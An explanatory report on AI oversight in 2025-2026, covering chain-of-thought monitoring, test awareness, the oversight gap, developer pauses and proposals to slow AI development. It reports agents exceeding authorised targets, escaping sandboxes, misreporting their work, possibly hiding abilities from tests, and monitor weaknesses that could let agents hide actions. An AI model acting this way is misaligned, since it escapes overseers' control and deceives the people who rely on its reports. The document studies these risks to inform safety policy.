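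OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, researchers give the model a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the text whether the hint changed the answer. In others, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to recognise which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheated its tests.

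The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitoring the chain of thought worked far better than looking only at actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did not make the reasoning much less informative, though monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

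Some of the results are directly useful to a weaker overseer. The monitor's predictions improved faster with more reasoning when it could read the model's chain of thought. A developer can also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. This makes the reasoning easier to monitor but uses more computing power and slightly reduces ability, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, though monitors learned more from its reasoning about the question than from its reply.

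### GPT-6 Astra and the case for relying on monitoring less

Less than nine months later, OpenAI's chief scientist was more worried. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that chain-of-thought monitoring is still critical for studying the company's new Astra models, but that OpenAI's evaluations show it can rely on the method less and less. He gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with using tools and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
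2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

Outside tests support the third reason. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a 50 per cent time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes when Astra has to answer without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at about 30 minutes for mathematics. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Their estimate is uncertain because Astra scored close to the maximum on their tests.

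A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss unwritten reasoning that would take a person half an hour. A model probably still needs to write out steps to plan a long attack on a computer network, but it may be able to decide to hide a mistake without writing anything down.

Pachocki hopes to repair some of the damage by learning how different training objectives affect a model's reasoning, and by giving monitors access to its internal activations as well as its text. Until then, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more often, which is partly why he wants AI development to slow down.

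Astra's behaviour in tests looks much better than Sol's. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

Astra may be better behaved, as Pachocki believes, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR warned in June that this could explain a later model misbehaving much less than Sol. METR had found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A zero on one test can't show which explanation is right, particularly when developers trust their view of the model's reasoning less than they did before.

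### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. A language model that recognises a test could behave the same way without anyone programming it to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. That model is now old, and its successors may well do better. However, the models were asked directly, so these results don't show whether they would notice a test unprompted and behave better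 as a result.

METR saw something closer to this in Sol, which often reasoned about METR's test environment. Researchers could see this reasoning because Sol wrote it down. If a model can recognise a test without writing anything, researchers lose their easiest way of finding out.

### The oversight gap

A reliable monitor is of limited use if it produces more alerts than people can investigate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount it gets. The paper distinguishes the oversight that research gets from oversight capacity, because a company may have the staff and tools to check something and still decide not to.

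Suppose a laboratory needs to review 1,000 software changes each week and reviews 900. If AI agents raise the number of changes to 2,000 and AI reviewers raise the total reviewed to 1,700, the laboratory reviews nearly twice as many changes as before, but the number left unreviewed triples from 100 to 300.

The need for oversight appears to be growing quickly, judging by the laboratories' own figures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. The Rundown AI explains that this figure measures how long the agents run, so much of that time may produce nothing useful, and somebody still has to find out which parts are useful. Kwa (2026) notes from Anthropic's figures that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If staff still read the same number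 of lines a day, the share of the code they read would have fallen to an eighth of what it was.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gives a person a chance to notice a mistake, and interventions will become less frequent as agents improve.

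Faster progress also leaves less time to study each model before the next one arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check on how much progress has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In its May 2026 review, METR had raised similar objections to an Anthropic staff survey.

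The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People were still debating in November whether they had, so the threshold gave little warning.

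### Evidence that the gap may be narrower

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress has stayed on its old trend, apart from one jump. The estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled includes unreleased models. Their inclusion is a reason to doubt the trend in released models, but it also means that outsiders have to take the steeper trend largely on trust.

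Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. This is compatible with METR's findings about Anthropic, which concern well-specified tasks. METR warns that its index covers easily verified work and may exaggerate the real improvement. If Naam is right, people have more time to prepare than the steepest charts suggest, though agents that often fail at real work also make more mistakes for people to catch.

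AI can also increase the amount of oversight. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would never accept. Automating routine work may also free researchers to check results. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating before people review it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run its models. OpenAI also says the working time it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. But not all of that time is spent checking AI research, and the median researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62 per cent between September and October alone.

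These tools mostly help when someone has already decided what to look for. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the proposed evaluations useful.

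## Limits that developers and governments have set on AI growth

Measurements of a model's abilities are most useful if someone has to act on them. Several developers have published rules that require them to add safeguards, delay a release or stop work if test results are bad enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back in 2026, which provides some evidence of how far developers will restrain themselves when rivals are close behind.

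### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to outside computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine a model's risk level, and Anthropic promised not to release a model until it had the safeguards for that level. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the third level, because evaluators thought it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released it with stricter protections.

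OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023, includes High and Critical capability levels. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards even during development, because it could attack other systems from inside the company before any customer has used it.

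These thresholds resemble Bostrom's ability tripwires, except that a company's managers have to act when one is crossed. They have the same weakness, because a model might hide a skill from the tests. OpenAI partly allows for weak tests by acting when it "cannot rule out" that a model is Critical. This helps when the evidence is unclear, but a model that hid its abilities well enough could still lead the company to rule out the danger.

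Managers can also change the rules. Anthropic originally promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4, its policy gave only general thresholds for that level, without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

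This change is defensible because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so the rule would not require either to stop. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

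### What developers held back in 2026

Most of the year's pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The first major restriction came before those incidents, in the spring, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. This limited who could use the model but did not stop Anthropic from training others, and by July the company had newer models for METR to review. The restriction may have had more effect on governments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), shared alarm about Mythos led American and Chinese officials to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel.

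OpenAI also paused its own staff's access to a model built for very long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company did so after seeing new kinds of failure that its usual tests had missed, and then used those failures to write new tests. In this case people noticed the danger by using the model, and no threshold would have warned them.

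A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face that month. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its leading models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Some smaller runs were still on hold in September. Other research continued, and OpenAI itself decided when its new security requirements were good enough for the paused work to resume.

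The new safeguards use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the amount needed for the monitored work. A rival with the same machines and no monitoring could therefore do about 20 per cent more of that work.

OpenAI then had to apply the Preparedness Framework to its Astra model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. The framework required OpenAI to slow development, but no law did. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and it began releasing the model within days, about four weeks after it first suspected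 that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more people working on defence. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches high-risk accounts more closely. These limits restrict customers much more than they restrict the model's developers, who still have to oversee the full version.

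In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The two companies therefore acted more alike than their announcements suggested.

OpenAI's next pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the pause followed an incident in which an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with different incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before announcing it. OpenAI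 said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

The pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, but no easy way to do this while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

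The public learned of this only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier that year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the repairs, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that it was safe to continue.

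OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not plan to release that version later. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

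OpenAI's decision to shelve a model on the eve of its developer conference is probably the best example of voluntary restraint in 2026. Anthropic launched a new model the same day. But OpenAI shelved its model for behaving badly, and customers may not have wanted an assistant that lied about its work. Withholding a well-behaved model because it was too capable for people to oversee would have been a harder test.

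### Does competition defeat voluntary restraint?

Competition does not always prevent a developer from restraining itself. OpenAI paused in the summer while its main rival was saying that it did not need to, then paused again in September. These pauses disprove the simplest version of the common argument that no developer can restrain itself for long because its rivals would overtake it.

Competition can encourage caution because developers also compete for staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had recently left. Losing researchers over safety fears may delay a company more than a two-week pause would.

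But these pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, and both left some research running. A developer two months ahead of its closest rival would lose less than a fifth of its lead in an 11-day stop, but a six-month stop would put it four months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will accept short delays, but neither has accepted one close to six months.

Anthropic's change of policy is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. Competition led the company to weaken its promise before it had to act on it, so a list of completed pauses will miss cases like this. Commercial pressure has also grown since October. AP's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, and shareholders who paid that price presumably expect rapid growth. It is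 too early to know whether they would tolerate a long pause. Competition does not prevent developers from stopping, but it already seems to limit how long they will stop.

### Proposals for slowing down together

A developer would lose less by slowing down if its rivals slowed down too. By August the leading companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, interpreted "pacing" as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Leaving the length open is sensible because nobody knows how long a safety problem will take to solve. However, without agreed standards, an outsider could hardly show that a company had broken such a promise.

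Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for those companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could have checked OpenAI's repairs before training resumed in October. Evaluators alone would not stop a race, because they can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot slow its rivals.

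*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the frameworks that developers now follow voluntarily. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, doubts that people could keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Business Today reports that he also criticised the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. A developer that assumes this has less reason to hold back.

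Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, made the most detailed case for slowing down in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement not based on a quantitative model. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most.

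His argument depends partly on how quickly AI research becomes automated. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years. He also expects much of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. If he is right, an overseer who waits for clear proof of danger may be less able to recognise it when it comes.

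Practising a stop can be justified even when the risk is below 50%, just as a driver at the top of a steep hill should test the brakes even if they are very likely to work. OpenAI's September pause partly supports this, because the company found several ways out of its research environments when it stopped to look for them. But a slowdown improves safety only if people use the time well, and some of Christiano's goals, such as international coordination, could take much longer than any pause so far.

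Others want to ban the most capable systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

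In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Parliament. No government has enacted such a ban. Florida's attorney general has sought a narrower limit, asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without external safety checks.

### Limits on computing power

A ban on superintelligence has to stop a project before the system exists, so regulators need something they can measure in advance. Many proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a useful rule of thumb is

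$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not cap how far a developer may exceed the threshold. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The example above falls below the threshold, but doubling its training text would take it above.

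Some draft treaties would cap the computation used to train AI. One, published by researchers at MIRI in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Governments would enforce it by tracking the specialised chips that developers need for large runs.

A compute cap is attractive when the intelligence gap is wide, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without understanding a model's output. A system also cannot pass the inspection by appearing less capable than it is. Disconnecting a system from the network has similar advantages, but a cap works before a superhuman system exists.

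The main objection to compute caps is that compute does not track capability closely enough. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after 32 months a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ at the start, so a fixed cap would be 16 times looser.

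Automated research could make this much worse. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's view that such research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the basic design of current language models. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer after training, which a limit on training compute would not cover. And a cap may block harmless systems, such as a very large model that only predicts the weather. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find an idea much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

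### The case against slowing down

Some experts think people are worrying about superintelligence too early. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that present systems are nowhere near people's general abilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of those abilities. If they are right, strict limits now would have real downsides and would guard against a distant danger. A ban would also be hard to define, because there is no agreed test for telling superintelligence from a very good AI system.

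Limits on AI growth could lead to deaths by delaying useful discoveries. If an AI system would discover a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay would mean about 5,000 more deaths. Mitchell mentions drug design and weather forecasting as fields where AI already helps, but she doubts that such applications need the systems of many cooperating agents that companies are now building. Her examples suggest that a carefully written limit on general systems could keep some of the benefits that a crude compute cap might lose.

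Supporters of rapid development also cite defence as a reason for it. Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, even though he wants the industry to slow down. For example, while testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites rely on. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security risk, and released new versions only after OpenAI told them.

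Defenders need strong AI if attackers have it, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. If hospitals need six months to do that, and attackers get an equally capable model in three, the hospitals are exposed for three months. Training a better model would reveal more flaws without making hospitals install fixes faster. The defence argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, but a weaker reason to train every new model as soon as possible.

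Rivalry between countries is probably the largest obstacle to a binding limit. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. His argument would be less convincing if China accepted the same limits. But Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. In talks in 2024, they had treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

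In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement limits how each country uses AI but leaves it free to build more capable systems, so neither had to give up its competitive position. An agreement to cap training would require much larger concessions, and each side would want to inspect the other's data centres.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks this may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China has little reason to accept a freeze because it is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in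 Chinese technology policy, pointed out that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.
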